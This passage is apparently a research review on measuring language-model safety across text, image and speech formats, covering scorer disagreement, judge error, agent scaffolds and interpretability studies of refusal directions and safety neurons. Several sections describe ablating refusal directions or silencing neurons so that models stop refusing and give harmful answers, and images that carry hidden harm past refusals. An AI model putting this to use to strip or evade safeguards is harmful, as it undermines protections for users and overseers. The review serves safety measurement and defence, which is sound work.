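Many text benchmarks have become too easy to show much difference between models. Stewart and colleagues began with four datasets from HELM Safety and found that models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items in three of them. They could analyse only HarmBench item by item. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations written by people.

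Spagliardi and colleagues show that item response theory can still separate these models, since scores as close as 0.957 and 0.999 can correspond to θ values nearly five units apart. This helps with ranking, but differences near the top depend on very few replies. If all 1,000 items had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, a model with one unsafe reply would have a θ 0.7 higher than a model with two. A single scoring error could therefore look like a substantial change between text and images.

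Items that every model passes cause a different problem. Analysts often discard them, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, because they do not help distinguish between models. That is reasonable for a single format, but it could hide the largest effects of a conversion. If all 20 models in a study refuse a request in text and only 10 refuse it as an image, an analyst who filters on the text results will remove the request before comparing the formats.

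A request that every model refuses in text is hard to analyse even if it is kept, because its text difficulty could be any sufficiently low number, so the size of the change has no upper limit. Li and colleagues' sample probably contains many such requests, because they kept only those that at least eight of their ten models refused in text. Researchers should discard a request only if models respond to it identically in both formats, and report the raw counts for requests with no variation in only one format. They could also add seed items that about half of the models refuse in text, so that refusals can rise or fall in the new format.

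## Studies of scorers, answer formats and access routes

A model's safety score can change a great deal when only the test procedure changes. In the factorial experiment by Li and colleagues, models refused drawn requests 5 points less often than typed ones on average. Changing the scorer, or replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones, can shift a score by more than that. Converting a benchmark to another format often changes the scorer, the question type or both.

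### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five text benchmarks that base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. They paired each benchmark's scorer with every benchmark's prompts, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three modified to remove refusals, and six that other developers had trained further, for example on medicine or finance.

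Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same reply, so differences between scorers on one prompt set cannot come from the model. The table shows how each scorer rated replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
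| HarmEval | A reply that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking the policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated nearly everything unsafe, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when comparing models.

They then measured how much a model's unsafe response rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, two scorers chosen at random would differ by about 17 points on average, and two prompt sets by about 11.

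The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive, which seems right given a sample of five benchmarks and 13 models. Each scorer combines a judge model, instructions, a scale and a threshold, so the experiment does not show which of these matters most.

JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most stable results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold. Part of the reason may be that it labels few replies unsafe, which leaves its rates less room to vary.

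Scorers disagreed most about replies to HarmEval's prompts, which its designers had selected for toxic wording. Many of the disputed replies discussed a harmful topic without giving clear instructions. If models reply more vaguely to pictures than to text, the score for the picture version will depend more on the choice of scorer.

Changing the procedure also reordered the models, mainly in the middle of the ranking. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, while one finance model moved nine places.

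### Categories of harm as traits

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed multitrait-multimethod analysis, a way to check whether a score reflects the trait it is named after or the method used to measure it. Researchers measure several traits by several methods. If the scores reflect the traits, scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method.

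Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. The table shows the average rank correlations between models' scores.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
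| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud passes the test because 0.842 is higher than 0.813. Models that rank as safe on one benchmark's fraud prompts tend to rank as safe on another's. But the margin is small relative to the uncertainty, since with 13 models a single rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.95. Both numbers would also be high if models differed only in their general tendency to refuse, which is more likely when the sample includes models with their refusals removed.

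A model's rank on one benchmark's privacy prompts poorly predicts its rank on another benchmark's privacy prompts, but predicts its rank on the first benchmark's other categories fairly well. The privacy score therefore seems to depend more on the benchmark than on how models handle privacy. One reason may be that the "privacy" label covers different things in different benchmarks, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label. They treat the analysis as exploratory.

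### Modalities as methods

Researchers could make the same table for a converted benchmark, with text, images and speech as the methods. Suppose models' ranks for fraud requests in text and in images correlate at 0.45, while their ranks for fraud and privacy requests correlate at 0.85 when both are images. The image scores would then mostly reflect how models handle images, such as how well they read them. If the two correlations were swapped, the image version would still measure something specific to fraud.

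Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 between typed and drawn requests and 0.56 between typed requests and pictures. These figures correspond to the first column of the table. The second column would require separate results for each category of harm.

Parallel forms can make the first column look too good, because a model's quirks on particular seed items carry over between formats. Using different seed items in each format avoids this. The scorer also has to be the same throughout, or the analysis will mix the scorer's effects with those of the modality.

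Choosing traits that are less alike than fraud and privacy would help. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would be a good pair, since greater caution raises the first score and lowers the second. However, as in the PISA trial, correlations cannot reveal a drop in scores that all the models share.

### Showing the judge the image

A text-only judge cannot see the image that a model is responding to. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) therefore gave the judge a written version of the harmful request in place of the image. The tested models received only the image and a neutral instruction.

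This substitute has one advantage for comparing formats. If the judge is given the same words whichever format the model received, its errors are more likely to cancel out. But the scoring then assumes that the picture conveyed those words to the model. If a model writes an ordinary template after seeing the picture of the forged doctor's note, a judge given the words "fake doctor's note" could count the template as harmful help.

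The alternative is a judge that can see images. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on about 400 replies from five models. In one item, the user shows a picture of a banknote and says they plan to print a million of them. Two people rated each reply from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 mean unsafe, 3 means safe but useless, and 4 and 5 mean safe and useful. A third person settled disagreements.

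The raters found about 11% of the replies unsafe. The table shows what share of the unsafe replies each judge found, and what share of the replies it flagged were unsafe. The last column gives the unsafe response rate these figures imply, which is 11% times the first share, divided by the second.

| Judge | Sees image | Has a model answer | Unsafe replies found | Flags that were correct | Implied unsafe rate |
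|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 32% | 58% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 28% | 45% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 48% | 56% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 51% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 34% | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 24% | 37% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 60% | 32% | 20% |

Noe and colleagues conclude that seeing the image helps the judge, but the rise from 28% to 32% is only one or two of about 40 unsafe replies. Giving the judge a reference answer written by a person made more difference. It helped GPT-4o find more unsafe replies, but GPT-4o also began to penalise safe replies that were curt, such as "No". A benchmark that has reference answers for its text version but not for its image version could therefore show a large gap between formats that comes only from the judge.

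Seeing images can also make a judge worse. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which tests web-browsing agents and not safety, GPT-4o decided which of two agents had done better on 25 tasks. It agreed with people 79% of the time when it read only a text log, 68% when it also had screen recordings, and 48% when it had only the recordings. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge can misread an image just as the tested model can, so the judge's comprehension needs to be checked too.

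### Judge errors in each format

To correct a gap between formats, researchers need the judge's error rates in each one. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of requests in both text and images. The judge finds 90% of the unsafe replies in text but only 60% in images, and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies in both. The measured rates are:

Text: 0.90 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 19.6%

Images: 0.60 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 13.6%

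The model looks 6 points safer with images because the judge misses more. Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation and recover the 20%.

A scorer's overall accuracy does not show whether it is equally accurate across formats. In Pan and colleagues' study of 24 input types, the majority vote of five judge models agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of 500 replies. Most of the 39 disagreements concerned borderline cases, and only five were clear mistakes by the judges. This is good overall agreement, but a disagreement rate of about 8% could, for example, average 4% for half of the formats and 12% for the other half.

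People also find replies to images harder to rate. Noe and colleagues' two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.81 for replies to text and 0.68 for replies to images with text, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human labels that researchers use to check a judge are therefore less reliable for images too.

The scoring scale also affects the gap between formats. Noe and colleagues found that, averaged over their two types of prompt, 10.7% of replies were unsafe with text alone and the same share with an image, so a pass-or-fail scorer would show no difference. But the share of replies that were both safe and useful fell from about 67% to 48% when an image was included, mostly because the open models gave short, useless answers to those requests.

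### Refusal phrases, blocked replies and transcripts

Some studies count refusals by searching for set phrases. D'Incà and colleagues used a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so the reply "I cannot make out the object in the picture" would count as a refusal. Replies that the input is unreadable are much more likely with images or speech than with typed text, so phrase counting can by itself create a difference in refusal rates between formats.

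By this count, Gemma 3, Molmo2 and InternVL 3.5 each refused 17% to 18% of one set of harmful image prompts, but a judge model rated 37%, 41% and 63% of their replies safe, respectively.

Content filters can also leave a study with missing replies. Noe and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter blocked some requests, and they left those requests out. Judging from the published percentages, the filter blocked 17 of the 80 image requests in the main comparison. Of the other 63 replies, 86% were safe and useful. Counting the blocked requests as useless would lower that to 68%, which is the better figure for people who use GPT-5 through Azure. If a filter blocks typed requests more often than images, the remaining requests will also differ between formats.

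Spoken replies usually need transcribing before a text judge can score them. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests aloud and the transcription garbles four of those refusals beyond recognition, the measured refusal rate is 76%. Researchers can check for such errors by having people label a sample of the recordings without seeing the transcripts.

### Multiple choice and open answers

Converting a benchmark may also change how the model has to answer. Lettered options are awkward to follow when read aloud, so the designers of a spoken version might drop them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of such a change in text by having five models answer 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

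| Benchmark | What it tests | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| AI factual recall | Knowledge about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Switching from multiple choice to open answers raised the three safety scores and lowered the score on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge. Gringras suggests that multiple choice may make sycophancy more likely because it displays the answer that agrees with the user. Having the right answer among the options presumably helps on MMLU.

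The scorer changed along with the answer format. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a judge model rated open-ended answers. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as effects of the whole procedure rather than changes in how safe the models are. A comparison of text with speech has the same problem if a program marks the typed answers and a judge model marks the spoken ones.

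The effect also differed between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models with multiple choice, and Opus was the best with open answers.

### Agent scaffolds

A scaffold is software that turns a model into an agent, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task into several model calls. In the main experiment, Gringras gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The first scaffold, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and combined the results.

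Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving that model out reduces the drop for map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

Three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, and map-reduce seldom passed the options to the calls that answered the parts. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions. Four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety in those four models may therefore come from a change in the question. The same can happen when a picture leaves out part of a request. Restoring the options also changed the instructions, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the options.

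The average hides large differences between models here too. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Some of these effects depend on how unreadable answers are scored. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score on the multiple-choice questions by 14.7 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and by 10.7 when Gringras left them out. For Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, leaving them out turned a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

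Gringras also used both a keyword search and a judge model to score 11,622 replies to harmful and harmless requests. Agreement between the two methods, measured by kappa, was only 0.35. Four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated with the keyword search.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among its sources. It then estimates how reliably an average score would rank respondents under new conditions of the same kind. For models tested in several formats, a simple version is:

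G = M / (M + I/k + E)

M is the variance between models' true average scores, I is the variance from formats affecting some models more than others, k is the number of formats tested, and E is the remaining error variance. G runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking.

If M is 40, I is 60 and E is negligible, testing in one format gives a G of 40/100, or 0.40. Averaging over three formats divides I by three, to 20, which raises G to 40/60, or 0.67. An equal drop in every model's score does not lower G, because it leaves their order unchanged. Deciding whether a model meets a fixed safety threshold requires a different coefficient, which also counts the shared differences between formats as error.

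Gringras estimates a G of 0.251 for the overall safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide, as expected with six models and four benchmarks, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very good. Gringras concludes that developers should not use one combined score to decide whether to release a model.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Much of the 15.1% comes from differences in the benchmarks' averages, such as 91% on BBQ and 34% on sycophancy, which do not affect how models rank. Rankings change between benchmarks because particular models do better on particular benchmarks, and this tendency explained only 1.9% of the variation.

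### The same model through two access routes

People mostly use ChatGPT through its website or app, whereas researchers usually test the underlying model through an API, which lets other software connect to it. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared the two routes in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026). They call the access route a "modality", although they sent the same written questions through both.

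They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. By each route, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, which gave 4,812 responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how often two runs of the same question gave different answers.

| Test | API correct | Chat correct | Two API runs differ | Two chat runs differ | API and chat differ |
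|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| BBQ with search | 77.8 | 75.9 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| SafetyBench with search | 80.6 | 84.4 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 11.3 |

Without search, the chat interface was 2 to 3 points less accurate on both benchmarks, though the difference was statistically significant only on SafetyBench. With search, it was the more accurate route on SafetyBench.

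The website adds its own instructions and moderation, so the access route can affect results even when the model is nominally the same. Comparing a voice app with typed requests sent through an API would mix the effect of speech with that of the route.

### Separating a format gap from run-to-run variation

The model's answers varied even when the same question was repeated by the same route. On BBQ with search, the three chat runs gave differing answers to 21% of the questions. Refusals were also inconsistent. The model declined to answer only six times in the whole study, on four questions, and for three of those questions it refused in just one of three runs by the same route.

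Some of the differences between the API and chat answers would therefore have occurred even if both runs had used the same route. Encarnación and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement were about 1.5 times as high between routes as within them (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9).

The same comparison works for formats. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p in text and q as an image. The chances that two runs give different results are:

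Two text runs: 2p(1 − p)

Two image runs: 2q(1 − q)

One of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two chances from the third gives (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, the three chances are 18%, 48% and 58%. The first two average 33%, which leaves 25%, the square of the true difference between the formats, 0.5.

Averaged over many requests, this excess measures how much the format changes the model's behaviour on individual requests, even when the changes cancel out in the overall rate. In the SafetyBench results without search, the excess is 10.3% minus 6.25%, or about 4%. Assuming that answers moved between two options, the route changed the chance of a given answer by roughly 20 points on a typical question (the square root of 0.04 is 0.2), although overall accuracy differed by only 2.6 points. The estimate is rough because it uses about 200 questions, but it suggests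 that each route did better on some questions and worse on others.

Run-to-run variation also affects the overall gap. The disagreement rates on the 203 SafetyBench questions imply that this variation alone gives the difference between one API run and one chat run a standard error of about 1.8 points. A researcher who ran each question once by each route could easily have found anything from a 1-point advantage for the chat interface to a 6-point advantage for the API. Averaging three runs per route reduces the standard error to about 1 point. To make these calculations for a converted safety benchmark, researchers need at least two runs of every request in each format. They should also collect all the runs over the same few days, as Encarnación and colleagues did, in case the developer updates the model between testing one format and the next.

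## Evidence from inside the models

Benchmark scores cannot show whether a model refuses requests in text, speech and images through the same internal process. Researchers can look for that process in open models, whose parameters are public. They can also alter it and see whether refusals change in every format, which is close to the test that Borsboom's causal view of validity requires. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats such evidence as one part of the case for construct validity.

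### What a refusal direction is

A language model processes a request in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers average these lists over requests the model refuses and over harmless requests it answers, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a refusal direction, a pattern of activity that accompanies refusing.

A pattern in a model's internal activity can accompany refusals without causing them, so researchers also test what happens when they change it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing one such pattern stopped chat models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

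Later work complicates this result. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research showing that many directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. For the same reason, a direction that controls refusal in two formats may reflect only a shared last step, where the model begins to refuse, rather than a shared way of recognising harm.

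### Speech

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five models that attach speech-processing components to a text language model. They used 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects, all read by a synthetic voice. They measured the refusal margin, which is how strongly the first word of the reply leans towards refusing rather than complying.

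In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the refusal direction at a middle layer of the language model lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the matching direction at the point where speech enters the language model changed the margin by only 0.01. The largest effects in the other four models were also inside the language model.

Foo and Lee then tested the direction from each format on the other. When Qwen2.5-Omni was processing speech, the direction derived from typed requests had 99% of the effect of the one derived from speech. On typed requests, the speech direction had 73% of the text direction's effect. This is the clearest evidence that two formats share a refusal process, though it may not apply far beyond plain speech. The recordings were word-for-word readings, so the model may form something like a transcript and treat it as text, which would not help it judge tone of voice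 or background noise.

The direction may also have little to do with harm, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee used naturally worded harmless requests instead, the direction's effect on the margin fell from 7.10 to 1.79. They therefore call it "refusal-linked" rather than specific to harm. They did not test recordings of human voices.

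Changes in the margin also poorly predicted what the models wrote. Removing the direction lowered the margin by 7.10 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 6.03 in another model, DeSTA2.5. It turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

### Images and video

D'Incà and colleagues took refusal directions from text and applied them to five vision-language models as the models captioned safe and unsafe images. Their method, MARS, amplifies only activity that already lies along the refusal direction. If it raises refusals more for unsafe images than for safe ones, the text direction must carry some information about what an image shows.

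At first, the direction separated the two kinds of image poorly, because images of any kind moved the models' activity along it. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average activity that plain coloured images produce (re-centring). The table shows refusal rates, in percent, for the three models they tested both ways.

| Model | Unsafe images, no intervention | Unsafe, without re-centring | Safe, without re-centring | Unsafe, with re-centring | Safe, with re-centring |
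|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 43.3 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 99.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 10.3 |

Molmo2 refused nearly everything before re-centring removed the effect of having a picture. Afterwards, it refused 68% of unsafe images and 7% of safe ones, so the text direction responds to harm in pictures once that effect is removed.

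The direction also worked on video, but the size of the effect varied by model. On unsafe videos with harmless typed prompts, the full method raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but it raised InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The best layer for the intervention also differed between models. An early version of the method, applied at one layer of Gemma 3, made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

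These results show that the text direction can make a model refuse images and videos, but not that a model normally uses it when declining a picture. Showing that would require removing part of the process and seeing whether refusals fall.

### The search for safety neurons

Li and colleagues did this with individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to a model's activity. They searched ten vision-language models for neurons that cause refusals, first with typed harmful requests and then with harmful images and a neutral instruction. The table shows how many neurons they found and how many percentage points refusal rates changed when they silenced the neurons found with typed requests. The column for typed requests averages over eight image conditions, including no image.

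| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Change for typed requests | Change for harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | −25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | −13.6 |
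| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −24.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | +0.2 |

The text neurons make up less than 0.01% of each model. Silencing the visual neurons lowered refusals by a median of 17 points on images from the collection used to find them, but had no consistent effect on new images. Those neurons may respond to features of the collection, since 82.5% of its harmful images came from one dataset.

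Li and colleagues conclude that text safety is concentrated in a few neurons and that visual safety is more spread out. They stress that visual safety is still present. For example, Gemma-4-31B refuses most harmful pictures, although the search found no visual safety neurons in it.

The last column of the table is evidence for a shared mechanism. Neurons found with text alone accounted for 20 points of picture refusals on average, and in Qwen3.5-9B they mattered more for pictures than for typed requests. About 70% of picture refusals remained after these neurons were silenced, but so did more than half of the refusals of typed requests, so the remaining picture refusals need not come from a separate visual process. In some models, silencing mostly removed stock refusal phrases, not the decision to refuse.

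Li and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that text safety takes up about five directions and visual safety at least 50. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing one visual direction cut refusals of images by 30 points, and removing 50 cut them by 53. But removing random directions also cut refusals, by 5 points for one and 25 for 50. Subtracting these leaves 25 and 28 points, so removing a single direction had nearly all of the effect specific to the visual directions. The estimate for text is based on a drop of only 5 points.

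### When the wording hides the harm

Cross-modal safety drift is a model's loss of caution when an image makes a harmless-sounding question dangerous. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that in a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to 53.3% when the harm was in the image.

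One analysis of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B compared pairs of inputs with the same unsafe image and the same intent. One prompt in each pair stated the harm, and the other used harmless wording. In both models, the two inputs lay close together on an axis representing meaning but far apart on the refusal axis. This suggests that explicit wording triggers refusal more strongly than the same intent conveyed by an image. It does not prove that the models understood both prompts equally well, because two inputs can be close on one axis and differ on many others.

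Xiao and colleagues also read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe replies. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element without treating it as dangerous, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving advice on swapping its parts.

Their attention figures are less persuasive. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on the text, while harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention on the image. An image usually has many more parts than a short request, so each part tends to get a smaller share. The comparison was also between text requests that the models refused and image requests that they failed to refuse.

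Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the models' response to explicit harm could help with hidden harm. They derived a pattern from the contrast between harmful text and failed image requests, refined it on a few hundred examples, and added it to the models' activity. On SIUO, a benchmark of images and questions that are harmful only together, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing more often.

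### One mechanism or two

These studies could mean either that text and images trigger the same refusal process, but images do so less reliably, or that each has a partly separate process.

Interventions derived from text had a large effect on refusals of images in most of the models that Li, D'Incà and their colleagues tested, which would be unexpected if the processes were separate. The evidence therefore favours a shared late stage, strongly for spoken text and moderately for images. The earlier step of recognising harm probably differs, because a model can't identify a gun in a photograph the same way it reads the word "gun". Most of the failures that Xiao and colleagues examined seem to arise after the model has identified the object and before it begins to refuse.

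It would help to run the test in reverse for images, by deriving a refusal direction from refused pictures and trying it on typed requests. A failure would be hard to interpret, however. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that a direction derived from English worked in every language tested, but directions derived from languages with weak safety training were often too weak or noisy to work in other languages. A direction derived from pictures may have the same problem if the model seldom refuses them.

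### Why a shared direction does not mean equal thresholds

Two formats can share a refusal direction and still have very different refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activity along the direction is above 0. In text, harmful requests average 1 and harmless ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If attaching an image adds 1 to every request, the rates rise to 98% and 50%. If attaching an image subtracts 1, they fall to 50% and 2%. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in all three cases.

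*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that attaching a white image to a request can shift how readily a model refuses it. It tested 17 open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, running some models with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, while refusals of harmful requests by one version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 61.8% to 29.3%.

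The paper rejects Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused many more harmless requests, but its refusals of harmful ones rose by less than 2 points. Li and colleagues also found a rise of less than 2 points, using requests that most models already refuse in text.

In item scores, such a shift looks the same as a test that has become harder or easier for every request, but the internal evidence helps to tell them apart. In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not affect how the model processed the request's words, yet refusals still changed. In one model, adding the image's internal effect to 100 text-only requests raised refusals by 21, and removing it from requests with an image lowered them by 17. A random change of the same size did neither.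 The image therefore seems to change how readily the model refuses, which makes the resulting gap a real difference in behaviour and not a measurement error.

It is hard to predict which way images will shift a model's internal activity. D'Incà and colleagues found that images moved it towards refusal. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports a shift away from refusal, with a boundary learned from text classing about 70% of unsafe requests with images as safe.

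In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared the shift that an image causes with the text refusal direction, at three layers in each of five models. The overlap averaged 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and it was positive in all 15 cases. Harmless images and images used in attacks shifted activity in similar directions, which again suggests that much of the effect comes from having an image at all. Undoing the shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points when they counted refusal phrases but by only 8 when a judge model rated the replies, so this evidence still depends on how replies are scored.

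### Why different neurons do not prove different constructs

A construct such as the tendency to decline harmful requests is defined by what a model does, and different components can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, a person uses different muscles to decline an invitation by phone than by letter, but may be acting on the same preference in both cases.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal in text, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Yet strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Similarly, even if typed and pictured requests had separate neurons, researchers would still need to check whether the two sets respond alike to safety training, and whether models that are cautious in one format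 are cautious in the other.

Internal evidence is more informative when a change of format switches off the refusal process. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two text models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, asked both as open questions and as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused when open. Their multiple-choice answers to those questions were correct about as often as their answers to the rest.

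In Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple choice, the similarity was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Disabling the components that select the answer letter raised the probability of refusal, but only from under 1% to about 5%. The results for Qwen3-8B were noisy and at most suggestive. In Llama, at least, the multiple-choice score measures the model's knowledge and is little evidence of what it would refuse. None of the studies of images or speech found such a complete change.

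### From open models to closed ones

All of these studies used open models. Yin and colleagues point out that closed models do not expose their internal activity, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests on them.

Yin and colleagues also found that the image shifts in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost unrelated, and that neither shift worked in the other model. This is only weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because separately trained models can represent the same thing with different patterns of numbers. The blank-image results give a better reason for caution, since the image made the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and the reasoning version looser by almost the same amount. If two versions of one model can differ that much, results from open models cannot predict the size or direction of the shift in a closed one.

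Li and colleagues found signs of a shared late stage of refusal both in models with added vision components and in most of those that handled images from the start, which makes it more plausible that closed models have one too. Developers of closed models could check by running the same tests. Outsiders can still attach a blank image to harmful and harmless requests and compare the refusal rates, though a commercial service's filters may cause some of the refusals.
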